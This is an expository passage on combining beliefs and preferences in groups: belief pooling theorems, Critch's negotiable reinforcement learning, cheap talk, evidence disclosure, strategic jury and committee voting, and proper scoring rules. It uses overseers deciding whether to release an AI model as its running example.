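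The condition limits how the group can combine beliefs, even though it covers only cases in which the relevant beliefs agree. The proof starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of 1/2. Every member is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so its probability must also be 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to events on which the members disagree, and show that the group's probability must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every event.

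The theorem does not determine the weights, and the weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities. If A's and B's utilities count equally, the group's release threshold is about 0.27. With equal weights on their beliefs, the group's probability is 0.3, so it blocks the model. If A's belief gets 60% of the weight, the probability falls to 0.25, so the group releases the model.

A serious objection is that members may agree on a probability only because each is missing what the others know. Mongin imagines an urn with a few white balls among many black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, then estimate the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Suppose that one ball in ten is white and both people draw white. Each knows the number is even only if the other also drew white, so each reports a probability of 10%.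 An observer who understands the set-up can infer from these reports that both drew white and the number is therefore even, but the average of the reports is still 10%.

Hearing each other's reports would correct this, so a group should share its evidence first and use the averaging method only for disagreements that remain. The disagreement between the overseers' 0.05 and 0.55 would remain because it comes from different priors.

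### Bets and shared risks

The restricted condition gives no weight to any agreement that involves different probabilities. This seems too strict for ordinary business, where people who disagree about the odds often make sensible deals. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) try to separate such deals from pure bets.

In their example of a bet, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't. Each expects to end up with about $1.33, but they have only two dollars between them, so they can't both gain on average, whatever the true probability is.

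In their example of a sensible deal, Agnes needs $1 million to start a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but can't afford to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at only 30% and offers the million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Agnes and Barry disagree widely about the company's chances, but the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because it would be worthwhile for both at any probability of success above 1/6.

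A change meets the no-betting criterion if everyone it affects prefers it and there is a single probability at which they would all still prefer it. The duel fails the second condition because the first man wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second only if the first man's chance is below 1/6.

One can check the criterion without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable probability exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state of the world. The duel fails because, with equal weights, the sum falls from 0 to −4 whoever wins. If the AI model is safe, releasing it would raise both overseers' utilities, and therefore the weighted sum under any weights, so the release passes.

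The release therefore meets the criterion, although averaging with equal weights would block it. The single probability can be A's own 0.05, at which B would also favour the release. But if B's 0.55 is right, A's expected utility from the release is −4.5. The criterion requires only that some shared belief would support the agreement, even if that belief is far too optimistic. Gilboa and colleagues chose a lenient test because they wanted to depart from the ordinary Pareto principle only where the case against it was strongest. They also mention a stricter alternative, suggested by Gayer in 2013, in which every member must gain according to every member's beliefs. The release would fail this test, since A would reject it at B's probability. The stricter test seems more suitable for a decision that could harm the public, although it would allow one very pessimistic member to block an otherwise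 sound agreement.

Both tests help only when the members want the same thing. When a country must decide whether to build nuclear power plants and its people disagree, it still needs a full ranking of the options, such as the one the 2004 method provides.

### When the group learns something

Linear averages of beliefs don't commute with Bayesian updating. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) uses a new version of the duel to show how this affects a group's decisions. The first man's utilities are as before, but the second man is reckless and obsessed with honour, so he values losing at 0 and winning at 1. The group's average utility is therefore 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second man wins. Not fighting is again worth 0 to everyone.

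There are three possibilities. The first man may be the stronger, in which case he would win. The second man may be the stronger, or he may have a superior weapon, and in either case he would win. Both men then learn that neither has a superior weapon. The table shows their probabilities before and after this news, and what the group's would be if it averaged theirs linearly or geometrically. (With three possibilities, geometric pooling averages the probabilities of each one by multiplying, as before, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.)

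| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has superior weapon | Expected utility of duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man, before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second man, before | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Linear group, before | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Geometric group, before | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 |
| First man, after | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Second man, after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
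| Linear group, after | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Geometric group, after | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 |

Both groups oppose the duel at first, against the wishes of both men. After the news, the geometric group narrowly favours it, but the linear group still opposes it. By Bayes' rule, the linear group's earlier figures of 0.50 and 0.10 should have become 0.83 and 0.17, which would make the duel worth 0.08. Beforehand, this group would therefore have planned to fight if it learned that there was no superior weapon, yet it refuses when the news comes. A group like this can't carry out its own plans, and Dietrich points out that others could exploit it by offering it a series of bets on which it is sure to lose.

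The linear group could follow Bayes' rule by shifting weight towards whoever predicted the news better, as with the priors of overseers B and C earlier. Here the first man would get three times the second man's weight. But the group would have to remember what each man predicted. Dietrich considers only rules that work from the members' current preferences, and he notes that adjusting the weights won't help such rules unless one member's beliefs get all the weight.

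His theorem concerns rules that turn the members' preferences into a group preference, where the members and the group all maximise expected utility. It imposes three conditions:

- **Dynamic rationality.** When everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- **Minimal Pareto principle.** If all members have the same beliefs about everything, and all are indifferent between two options, then the group is indifferent too.
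- **Continuity.** Very small changes in the members' preferences never cause a sudden jump in the group's.

If the members' utilities stay fixed and there is always at least one state that none of them rules out, the only rules that meet all three conditions add up utilities with fixed weights and combine beliefs by a weighted geometric average.

Dietrich's Pareto condition is much weaker than the one from 2004. He thinks that even agreement on a probability can be spurious. For example, some people may believe that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy because they trust the government advisers who said so. Others may believe it because they think the advisers said the opposite and are usually wrong. The two groups agree on the probability of harm only because they disagree about the advisers. Dietrich avoids all such cases by applying the condition only when members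 agree about everything.

The theorem requires at least three states, or exactly one. With two states, such as "dangerous" and "safe", any fact that rules out one of them settles the question, so linear averaging cannot go wrong. Real overseers also learn from inconclusive tests, so the states must include the test results as well as the danger.

How finely members describe the states can also change the answer. In an earlier example, geometric pooling gave A and B a probability of 0.67 when A's private test justified 0.8. If they instead report a probability for each combination of danger and test result, A gives zero to every combination with a negative result, and a geometric average that includes a zero is zero. The group's probability of danger is then 0.8, as it should be. But such a report reveals A's test result to everyone, so it wouldn't suit an overseer that must keep the result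 secret. Dietrich acknowledges that linear averages have an advantage here, because a finer description doesn't change them as long as the members' own probabilities stay the same.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that the 2004 theorem and Dietrich's both settle the group's beliefs and its utilities together. They argue that there is no reason for one theorem to determine both, because what the group should believe is a question about evidence and how it should weigh its members' interests is an ethical question.

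Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on events for which the members' probabilities can be made as close as one likes. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will still give a probability of about one in ten that its sixth decimal digit is a 7. Pivato and Tchouante find that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but that the group may hold any beliefs. They then propose a separate principle for beliefs, which leads to a weighted average of the members' beliefs when all members maximise expected utility. A group could accept the result about utilities without this principle, and choose a pooling formula that suits how its members' evidence overlaps.

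### A machine built by parties who disagree

All these methods overrule the two men who want to duel, at least in the 2004 version. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, assumes that nobody can overrule the people involved. Two parties, perhaps companies or countries, are considering whether to build an AI system together that will act for both of them. They have different aims and beliefs, and either can refuse to take part. Critch asks which policies for the system are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each party judges by its own beliefs.

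In one of his examples, Alice and Bob own a robot that will decide how to divide a cake. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, even though neither cares about the colour.

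A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights would never choose the policy they both prefer. With roughly equal weights it would always cut the cake in half, and with very unequal weights it would always favour the same person. To do better, it has to change the weights after seeing the colour.

Critch works out how the weights must change. Because the machine can also choose at random between policies, every Pareto optimal policy maximises

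w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂

for some weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁ is the utility that the first party expects according to its own beliefs, and E₂ is the same for the second party. A party works out its expected utility by considering everything the machine might observe, and multiplying the probability of each observation by the utility it expects in that case. An observation that a party thought unlikely therefore counts for little in that party's calculation. Once the machine has made an observation, it should choose the action that maximises

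w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two parties gave the observation in advance, and E₁ and E₂ now take it into account.

The machine thus judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the party that predicted the observations better. Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and the machine observes something to which the first party gave a probability of 0.8 and the second gave 0.2. The new weights are in the ratio

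(0.5 × 0.8) : (0.5 × 0.2) = 4 : 1

so the first party now has 80% of the weight. A second observation like the first would make the ratio 16 to 1, and one that the second party had predicted equally well would bring it back to 1 to 1. If the parties have the same beliefs, they always make the same predictions and the weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's weighted sum as a special case.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the weights apply to the parties' aims as well as their beliefs. In effect, the parties have bet influence over the machine on their predictions. Each agrees to have less influence if its predictions turn out badly in return for more if they turn out well, and each expects to gain. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to two people betting $100 on the year of Michael Jackson's birth, which matters to them only because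 it decides who pays.

Critch's result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so that neither wants to revise its own. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, Alice would do better to learn it from him than to bet against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights, and even a policy that ignores Bob completely can be Pareto optimal. Alice and Bob would still have to bargain over the weights, and if they failed to agree, each would get only what they could achieve alone.

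### Whether to honour the agreement

Critch's machine would let the two gentlemen fight. By his own beliefs, each man expects 0.10 from the duel, so calling it off would be worse for both, and no Pareto optimal policy would do that. The cake policy is also a pure bet by the no-betting criterion. Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Their utilities total 40 if they share the cake, but only 30 if one of them gets all of it, whatever the colour. Critch therefore accepts the kind of agreement that Mongin says should be given no weight.

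They disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. Mongin is thinking of someone who decides on behalf of others and needs a justification, while Critch is thinking of parties who must be persuaded to sign. If two countries can each build their own AI system, telling them that their reasons for sharing one are inconsistent won't help much. A shared system that ignored their confidence in their own forecasts would look worse to both, and they might race each other instead, with less time to make either system safe. Critch wants to make cooperation attractive enough to prevent this.

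This is a good argument for letting parties bet with what belongs to them. It is weaker when other people bear the consequences, as they do in the overseers' case. Suppose A and B build a machine to decide whether to release this AI model and later ones, and give their original utilities equal weight. The machine releases the first model, since both want it to. B gave a probability of 0.55 that the model was dangerous and A gave only 0.05, so if it proves dangerous, the weights shift to 11 to 1 in B's favour. Because B minds harm less than A does, the machine will then release the next model at any agreed probability of danger below about 0.52, up from 0.27 before. If the first model proves safe, the weights shift to about 2 to 1 in A's favour, and the threshold falls to about 0.20. The machine therefore becomes more permissive after releasing a dangerous model and stricter after releasing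 a safe one. Each overseer accepted this in advance because it expected to win the bet, but the public is unlikely to want its protection to depend on which of them won.

A group can reward good predictions without this side effect. It can average its members' priors once and then apply Bayes' rule, while keeping the weights on their utilities fixed. In the earlier example, this shifts the weights on their beliefs by the same 4 to 1. B then has more influence over the group's estimate of how dangerous the next model is, but not over how much danger to accept. Judged by their own beliefs and aims, A and B both lose something, because they can no longer bet. That loss seems reasonable for bodies that act on behalf of other people.

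One could defend Critch's rule by treating it as a matter of fact whose aims are right. Critch notes that his machine behaves as though one of the two parties is right about both the world and what to value, and the observations show which. If good predictions were evidence of good values, it would make sense to shift both weights together. But Critch finds this reading somewhat unnatural, and it is hard to see why an overseer that forecasts accidents well should be a better judge of how bad they are.

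Even parties that are free to bet may not keep to the result. After a few surprising observations, one of them could have very little influence over a machine it helped pay for. Critch and Russell say that their approach could make negotiations more successful "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after its bets were settled. A country that could switch off its share of the system might not be willing, and if the other country foresaw this, it would have less reason to sign.

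## Why parties with different aims withhold or distort information

So far, overseers A and B have reported their tests honestly. Now suppose that A alone decides whether to release the AI model. B has run its own test and can tell A the result, but A cannot check what B says.

B's message can change the decision only if A's own test is negative. If A's test is positive, the pooled probability of danger is at least 0.2, and A blocks the model whatever B says. The table shows what happens after a negative test if A believes B.

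| B's test | B's message | Probability A infers | True probability | A's decision | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | "negative" | 0.015 | 0.015 | release | 2.9 |
| positive | "positive" | 0.2 | 0.2 | block | 0 |
| positive | "negative" | 0.015 | 0.2 | release | 2 |

At a probability of 0.2, B still wants the release, so it gains by claiming a negative result when its test was positive. It also wants the release when its test is negative, so it would send the same message in both cases. A can work this out, so it ignores the message and relies on its own test.

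B's lie therefore deceives nobody, but A loses evidence that it would have used. A's expected utility is 0.28, instead of the 0.44 it would have had with both results. B is better off than if A had known the truth (1.84 compared with 1.52), because A releases the model more often when it knows less.

If B makes the decision and A reports, both overseers are worse off. A's message matters only when B's test is positive. In that case A wants to block the model whatever its own test showed, so it would always claim a positive. B therefore ignores the claim and releases the model even when both tests are positive. B's expected utility falls from 2.16 to 2, and A's falls from 0.12 to −1. A would gain a great deal from being believed, but it can't convince B just by promising to be honest.

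Different aims don't always have this effect. If A's adviser were an overseer with a release threshold of 0.15, it would want to block at 0.2 and release at 0.015, as A does, so it would report its test result truthfully. The adviser has a reason to withhold or distort information only when some combination of evidence leads to a probability between the two thresholds.

### What cheap talk can convey

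Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and nobody can check them. B's message to A conveys nothing, but *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can convey something when the parties' aims are closer. In the paper's model, a sender knows a number that a receiver needs. The receiver gets a message from the sender and then takes an action that affects them both.

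For example, suppose a laboratory has learned how long a regulator should delay a release. By the regulator's standards, the right delay is t years, where t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The laboratory is slightly more cautious and wants a delay of t + 0.1 years. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one it wants.

The laboratory can't credibly report the exact value of t. If the regulator believed the laboratory's figures, the laboratory would add 0.1 to each. If the regulator expected this and subtracted 0.1, the laboratory would add 0.2.

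The laboratory can, however, credibly choose between two vague messages. Suppose it says "short" when t is below 0.3 and "long" when t is above 0.3. The regulator responds by setting the delay at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When t is exactly 0.3, the laboratory wants a delay of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. When t is smaller, it does better by saying "short", and when t is larger, it does better by saying "long". This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only its own behavior.

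A third message would not work. At each boundary between two ranges the laboratory must be indifferent between the two delays, so each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Even if the first range had almost no width, the next two would be at least 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which add up to more than 1. With a bias of 0.01 the laboratory can use up to seven messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it can convey nothing.

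Crawford and Sobel proved that this pattern holds generally under standard assumptions: the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in part of the original proof, but the theorem stands. There is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the parties are not guaranteed to communicate as well as they could.

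With two messages, the regulator's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it learns nothing. The laboratory's expected loss is 0.041. If the laboratory could commit to reporting t exactly, its loss would fall to 0.01 and the regulator's to zero, so the laboratory is worse off for being able to exaggerate. The regulator would also do better to let the laboratory set the delay, since every delay would then be wrong by only 0.1, for a loss of 0.01. But delegating helps the regulator only because the bias is small. Overseer A would not want to let B decide, because B would release the model whatever its own test showed.

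Committees face a version of the same problem. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) considers members whose aims conflict and whose evidence can have any strength. Each member can credibly report only which rough category their evidence falls into, and these reports work like votes. The categories can be finer when the conflict is smaller. A yes-or-no vote discards how strong each member's evidence is, but members with conflicting aims would exaggerate if the committee asked for more detail. In this model, every member still prefers the committee's decision to one that a single member makes on their own evidence.

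Li and Suen also ask whom a decision-maker should appoint to such a committee. In their model, the decision-maker does better with less partisan members than with members who share the decision-maker's bias, because less partisan members share evidence more freely with each other.

### Evidence that others can check

Some evidence is harder to lie about. If a laboratory has signed B's test report, for instance, B can keep it secret but can't alter it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, and contrasts them with cheap talk.

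If A knows that B has a signed report, B can no longer hide a positive result. B would show a negative one, so when B shows nothing, A concludes that the test was positive and blocks the model.

When there are more than two possible results, the same reasoning applies one step at a time. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has tested its model and received a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The developer wants others to think the score is high.

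- A developer with a 5 shows it, because silence could only make the model look worse.
- Silence now suggests a score between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so developers with a 4 or a 3 show theirs too.
- Silence then suggests 1 or 2, so a developer with a 2 also shows its score.

Only a developer with a score of 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure, so others can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen without a law requiring disclosure, but only if everyone knows that the evidence exists.

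Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B never ran a test, and B shows its report only if it has a negative one. If the model is dangerous, B stays silent with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the model is safe, B stays silent with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. After a negative test of its own, A's probability of danger rises from 0.06 to about 0.09, which is still below its threshold, so B can now hide a positive test and A will still release the model. This works as long as A thinks the probability that B ran a test is below 7/11, or about 64%.

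In such a case, only some of the developers that have scores disclose them. If half of all developers run no test, and untested models would score 3 on average, an observer would expect a silent developer's model to score about 2.6. Developers with a 3 or more therefore disclose, while those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, because observers can't distinguish them from developers that never tested.

A party can also mislead others by running several tests and showing only the best result. A negative result from B's kind of test normally multiplies the odds of danger by 1/4. But if B ran three independent tests and would show a negative result if it got at least one, seeing that result multiplies the odds only by about 1/2. A therefore needs to know both that the result is genuine and how many tests B ran.

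Unravelling can also hurt a party that has an innocent reason for silence. If the law forbids B from releasing a test report and A doesn't know this, A will take B's silence as a sign of a bad result, even if the result was good.

### Votes that matter only when they are decisive

The jury theorem assumes that members vote according to their own evidence. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out in 1996 that voting this way can be irrational even when everyone has the same aims. A vote changes the outcome only when the other votes are evenly balanced, or one short of the quota, so a rational voter should ask what would be true in that case.

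Suppose three overseers all have B's aims, and therefore a release threshold of 0.6. Each has run an independent test, they can't talk to each other, and they block the model if at least two vote to block it. An overseer with a positive test knows that its vote matters only if the other two disagree. If those two vote according to their tests, disagreement means that one test was positive and the other negative, so their results cancel. The overseer's own positive test then makes the probability of danger 0.5, which is below the 0.6 threshold, so it should vote for release despite its test.

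Honest voting is therefore not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, votes still carry information, but an overseer with a positive test votes to block only about 86% of the time.

The quota causes the problem. If blocking required all three votes, an overseer's vote would matter only when the other two had voted to block, which suggests two positive tests. The probability would then be 0.94 if the overseer's own test were positive and 0.5 if it were negative, so the overseer would want to vote according to its test either way.

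The effect can be extreme in larger groups. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, imagine landlords voting on a housing tax that may raise or lower rents. They all want the tax only if it raises rents. If it does, each landlord has a 0.9 probability of privately suspecting so. If it lowers rents, each still has a 0.4 probability of suspecting that it raises them.

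If there are many landlords and all of them follow their hunches, the right side almost always wins. But suppose there are eleven, both effects are equally likely beforehand, and one landlord works out when her vote would matter. The other ten must have split five to five. Such a split is much more likely if the tax lowers rents, by a factor of

(0.4 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.1))⁵ ≈ 135

Her hunch that the tax raises rents multiplies the odds of that conclusion by only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. In the one situation where her vote counts, the odds are therefore 60 to 1 that her hunch is wrong, so she should vote against the tax whichever hunch she has.

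Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to criminal juries in 1998. Requiring a unanimous verdict, which many people think protects innocent defendants, can lead jurors to vote guilty despite having evidence of innocence. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. If the others vote honestly, they must all have evidence of guilt, which would normally outweigh her evidence of innocence, so she should vote guilty too. But if everyone always voted guilty, their votes would contain no information, and she should rely on her own evidence. In equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty just often enough to make each of them indifferent between the two votes.

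The table shows this for jurors whose evidence is right 70% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal are equally bad, and the jurors don't talk to each other.

| Jury | Jurors who vote guilty despite evidence of innocence | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, two votes convict | 0% | 22% | 22% |
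| Three, unanimous, honest votes | 0% | 3% | 66% |
| Three, unanimous, strategic votes | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| Six, four votes convict | 0% | 7% | 26% |
| Six, unanimous, honest votes | 0% | 0.1% | 88% |
| Six, unanimous, strategic votes | 65% | 19% | 48% |

A jury of six that must be unanimous would almost never convict an innocent defendant if its members voted honestly, but when they vote strategically it convicts 19% of innocent defendants, more than twice as many as a jury that needs only four votes. A very large jury that must be unanimous would convict about 23% of innocent defendants and acquit about 47% of guilty ones. The rates of both mistakes approach zero as the jury grows if conviction requires any fixed fraction of the votes short of unanimity.

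The same reasoning applies to a rule that allows a model's release only if every overseer approves. An overseer whose test result is mildly worrying might reason that its objection matters only if all the others approve, in which case they presumably had reassuring results. It might then approve too. If several overseers reason this way, the rule offers less protection than it seems to.

People may also withhold weak evidence by not voting. Suppose one overseer judges a question correctly 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If all three vote, the majority is right about 79% of the time, but if the weaker two abstain, the group is right 90% of the time. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) studies this in large electorates whose members share an aim but differ in expertise. The least expert abstain, but people with only moderate expertise keep voting however large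 the electorate gets. In simple examples turnout settles at 50% to 60%, which is the best level for the group even though the abstainers' evidence goes unused.

### Talking before the vote

Jurors usually talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2014; first published in 2000) adds a non-binding straw poll before the final vote. If the jurors have the same aims, each can safely reveal her evidence, because the others will use it as she would. They then all vote for the verdict that the combined evidence supports. A jury of six that must be unanimous therefore makes no more mistakes than the jury in the table that needs four votes.

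Coughlan found that no voting rule gets jurors to reveal all their information if they are known to have different aims. A straw poll between A and B would have the original problem, because B would claim a negative test to win A's vote.

Coughlan also considered mistrials. The calculations above treat every failure to convict as an acquittal, but in many courts a divided jury leads to a mistrial. A vote for acquittal can then change the outcome whether the other jurors all favour acquittal or all favour conviction, so a juror who knows only that her vote is decisive can no longer infer that the others have evidence of guilt. Under some conditions this makes honest voting an equilibrium again, and unanimity then performs better than any other rule.

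Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved in 2007 that when a group can talk freely before it votes, all voting rules except unanimity make the same set of outcomes possible. Suppose the discussion ends with a recommendation and every member votes for it. Only a unanimity rule would let one member change the result by voting differently, so under the other rules nobody has a reason to. A group could therefore reach the same outcome with a simple majority or a two-thirds majority.

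The theorem doesn't imply that the discussion will be honest or that the group will choose well. One possible outcome is that everyone ignores the evidence and votes for the same option from habit. But the theorem suggests that a committee's designers may gain less from adjusting the quota than from improving the discussion.

It can also matter whether members know each other's aims. Li and Suen report that Austen-Smith and Feddersen constructed examples in 2006 in which members were unsure of each other's aims, and discussion could bring out all the evidence under majority rule but not under unanimity.

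### How people voted in experiments

Ordinary jurors probably don't think about the situation in which their vote would decide the verdict. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says the theory is "not a claim about how people actually reason". People might still vote roughly as it predicts, and economists have tested this in the laboratory.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested juries of three and six people, varying whether they decided by majority or unanimity and whether members could deliberate. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

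The juries' verdicts fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted that unanimity would convict more innocent defendants than majority rule, but in the experiments it convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but less often when more is at stake. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, so such mistakes protect defendants in a way that the original theory leaves out.

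Other evidence on strategic voting is mixed. McMurray cites several laboratory experiments in which people voted strategically, and one, by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, in which they failed to do so even in a very simple setting.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested how talking affects group decisions. Some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. The groups decided by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. When participants couldn't talk, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. When they could talk, these differences shrank considerably and every kind of group made better decisions. Participants addressed their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed their private information.

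The smaller differences between rules fit Gerardi and Yariv's theorem well. People were more honest than theory would predict, given that those with conflicting interests often had something to gain from lying. This may be because many people dislike lying, or being caught, enough to give up a modest reward. In the overseers' example, if A believed B's messages, lying about a positive test would gain B an average of 1, because there is an even chance that A's test is negative, in which case the release is worth 2 to B. If a bad conscience or a damaged reputation would outweigh that gain, B would tell the truth and A could believe it.

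Real overseers might be less honest than the participants in these experiments. Their stakes are higher, their staff may feel a duty to the institution's mandate, and they can mislead without lying outright by choosing which test to run or which result to mention. But they deal with each other repeatedly, so a reputation for honesty matters more to them than to strangers. The experiments give some reason to let overseers talk before they vote, but they are weak evidence that overseers with conflicting mandates would reveal everything.

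### Opposed voters and coalitions

The jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Deng and colleagues ask what happens when voters want opposite things in every situation. In their main example, tenants and landlords vote on a housing tax. Tenants want the tax if it lowers rents and oppose it otherwise, while landlords want the opposite. If everyone knew the effect of the tax, the larger group would outvote the smaller one. Deng and colleagues call this result the informed majority decision, and ask whether the vote will still produce it when people have only hunches about the effect.

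They also allow whole groups to change their votes together, which removes the puzzle about the eleven landlords. In a large electorate of landlords alone, honest votes almost always produce the outcome they all want, so no group of them could gain much by voting differently. A single landlord's calculation matters only in a tie, which almost never happens. This argument doesn't apply to a panel of three overseers, where one vote often decides the outcome.

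When tenants also vote, landlords need more than a bare majority to be sure of winning. Suppose each hunch is right 80% of the time, and 55% of voters are landlords who vote according to their hunches. If the tax would raise rents, about 0.55 × 0.8 = 44% of all voters are landlords who vote for it. If every tenant votes against it, the tax loses, even though most voters would want it if they knew its effect. If 70% of voters were landlords, about 56% of all votes would be landlords' votes for the option that is right for them, which would win however the tenants voted. In this example, landlords must make up more than 62.5% of voters for that to happen.

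Below the line, the landlords can respond to the tenants' plan. If they expect every tenant to vote against the tax, landlords with a hunch that it lowers rents can sometimes vote for it anyway, to offset the tenants' votes. But the tenants would then do better to vote for the tax, so that it passes even when it lowers rents, and the landlords would have to change their plan again. Deng and colleagues prove in general that majority voting has no stable outcome when the larger group is below a critical size. Above that size, every stable outcome gives the larger group what it would want if fully informed.

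They also designed a mechanism that gives voters no reason to misreport and sometimes lowers the critical size. But they proved, under mild assumptions, that no mechanism can reliably reach the informed majority decision when the two groups are nearly equal in size. Less accurate hunches make the problem worse.

The tenants' plan depends on coordination. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stable outcome in favour of the informed majority exists if no coalition can exceed a certain share of the voters. This limit stays above zero even when the majority is very slim, and is higher when people have more accurate information.

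The housing example shows how this can work when 55% of voters are landlords and the tenants split evenly on the tax. If the tax raises rents, it gets 66.5% of all votes, with 44% coming from landlords and 22.5% from tenants. Tenants making up at least 16.5% of all voters would have to switch together to defeat it. Han and colleagues find the same pattern in their general model, where members of the minority split evenly between the two options when the groups are almost equal in size, and all vote the same way when the majority is large.

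## Rules and payments that reward honest reports

Someone who needs an honest forecast can pay for accuracy, but one obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. Neyman imagines a forecaster whose client pays her the probability she gave to whatever happens. She thinks tomorrow has a 70% chance of being sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy. If she reports what she believes, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects to earn 0.7.

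Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximises her expected payment only by reporting her true probabilities. The best known is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster loses the squared error of her report.

Suppose she believes the probability is p and reports x. Her expected loss is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term. The term before it is zero if x = p and positive otherwise, so she does best to report honestly. A dishonest report raises her expected loss by the square of the difference between x and p. If overseer B believes that an AI model is dangerous with probability 0.5 but reports 0.06, its expected loss rises by (0.5 − 0.06)², or about 0.19.

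There are many other proper rules, and one can construct any of them for a yes-or-no question by drawing a curve that bends upwards between the probabilities 0 and 1. When the forecaster reports x, the client draws the straight line that touches the curve at x. The line's height at 1 is the forecaster's payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is her payment if it doesn't. If she believes the event has probability p, her expected payment is the line's height at p. The line is below the curve everywhere except at x, so her expected payment reaches the curve's height at p only if she reports p.

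The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes dismissing rare events much more heavily than the quadratic score does. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 and a forecaster says 1 in 10,000, her expected score falls by only 0.0001 under the quadratic rule but by 0.036 under the logarithmic rule. This makes the logarithmic score better suited to catastrophic risks, although an expert who calls an event impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens.

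### Hanson's market scoring rule

A scoring rule gives each person a reason to be honest but doesn't combine their forecasts. A betting market combines them, but it needs people willing to bet against each other, and the no-trade theorem suggests that rational people often won't. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, joined the two ideas. Anyone may change a single public forecast, and whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. A sponsor covers the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts.

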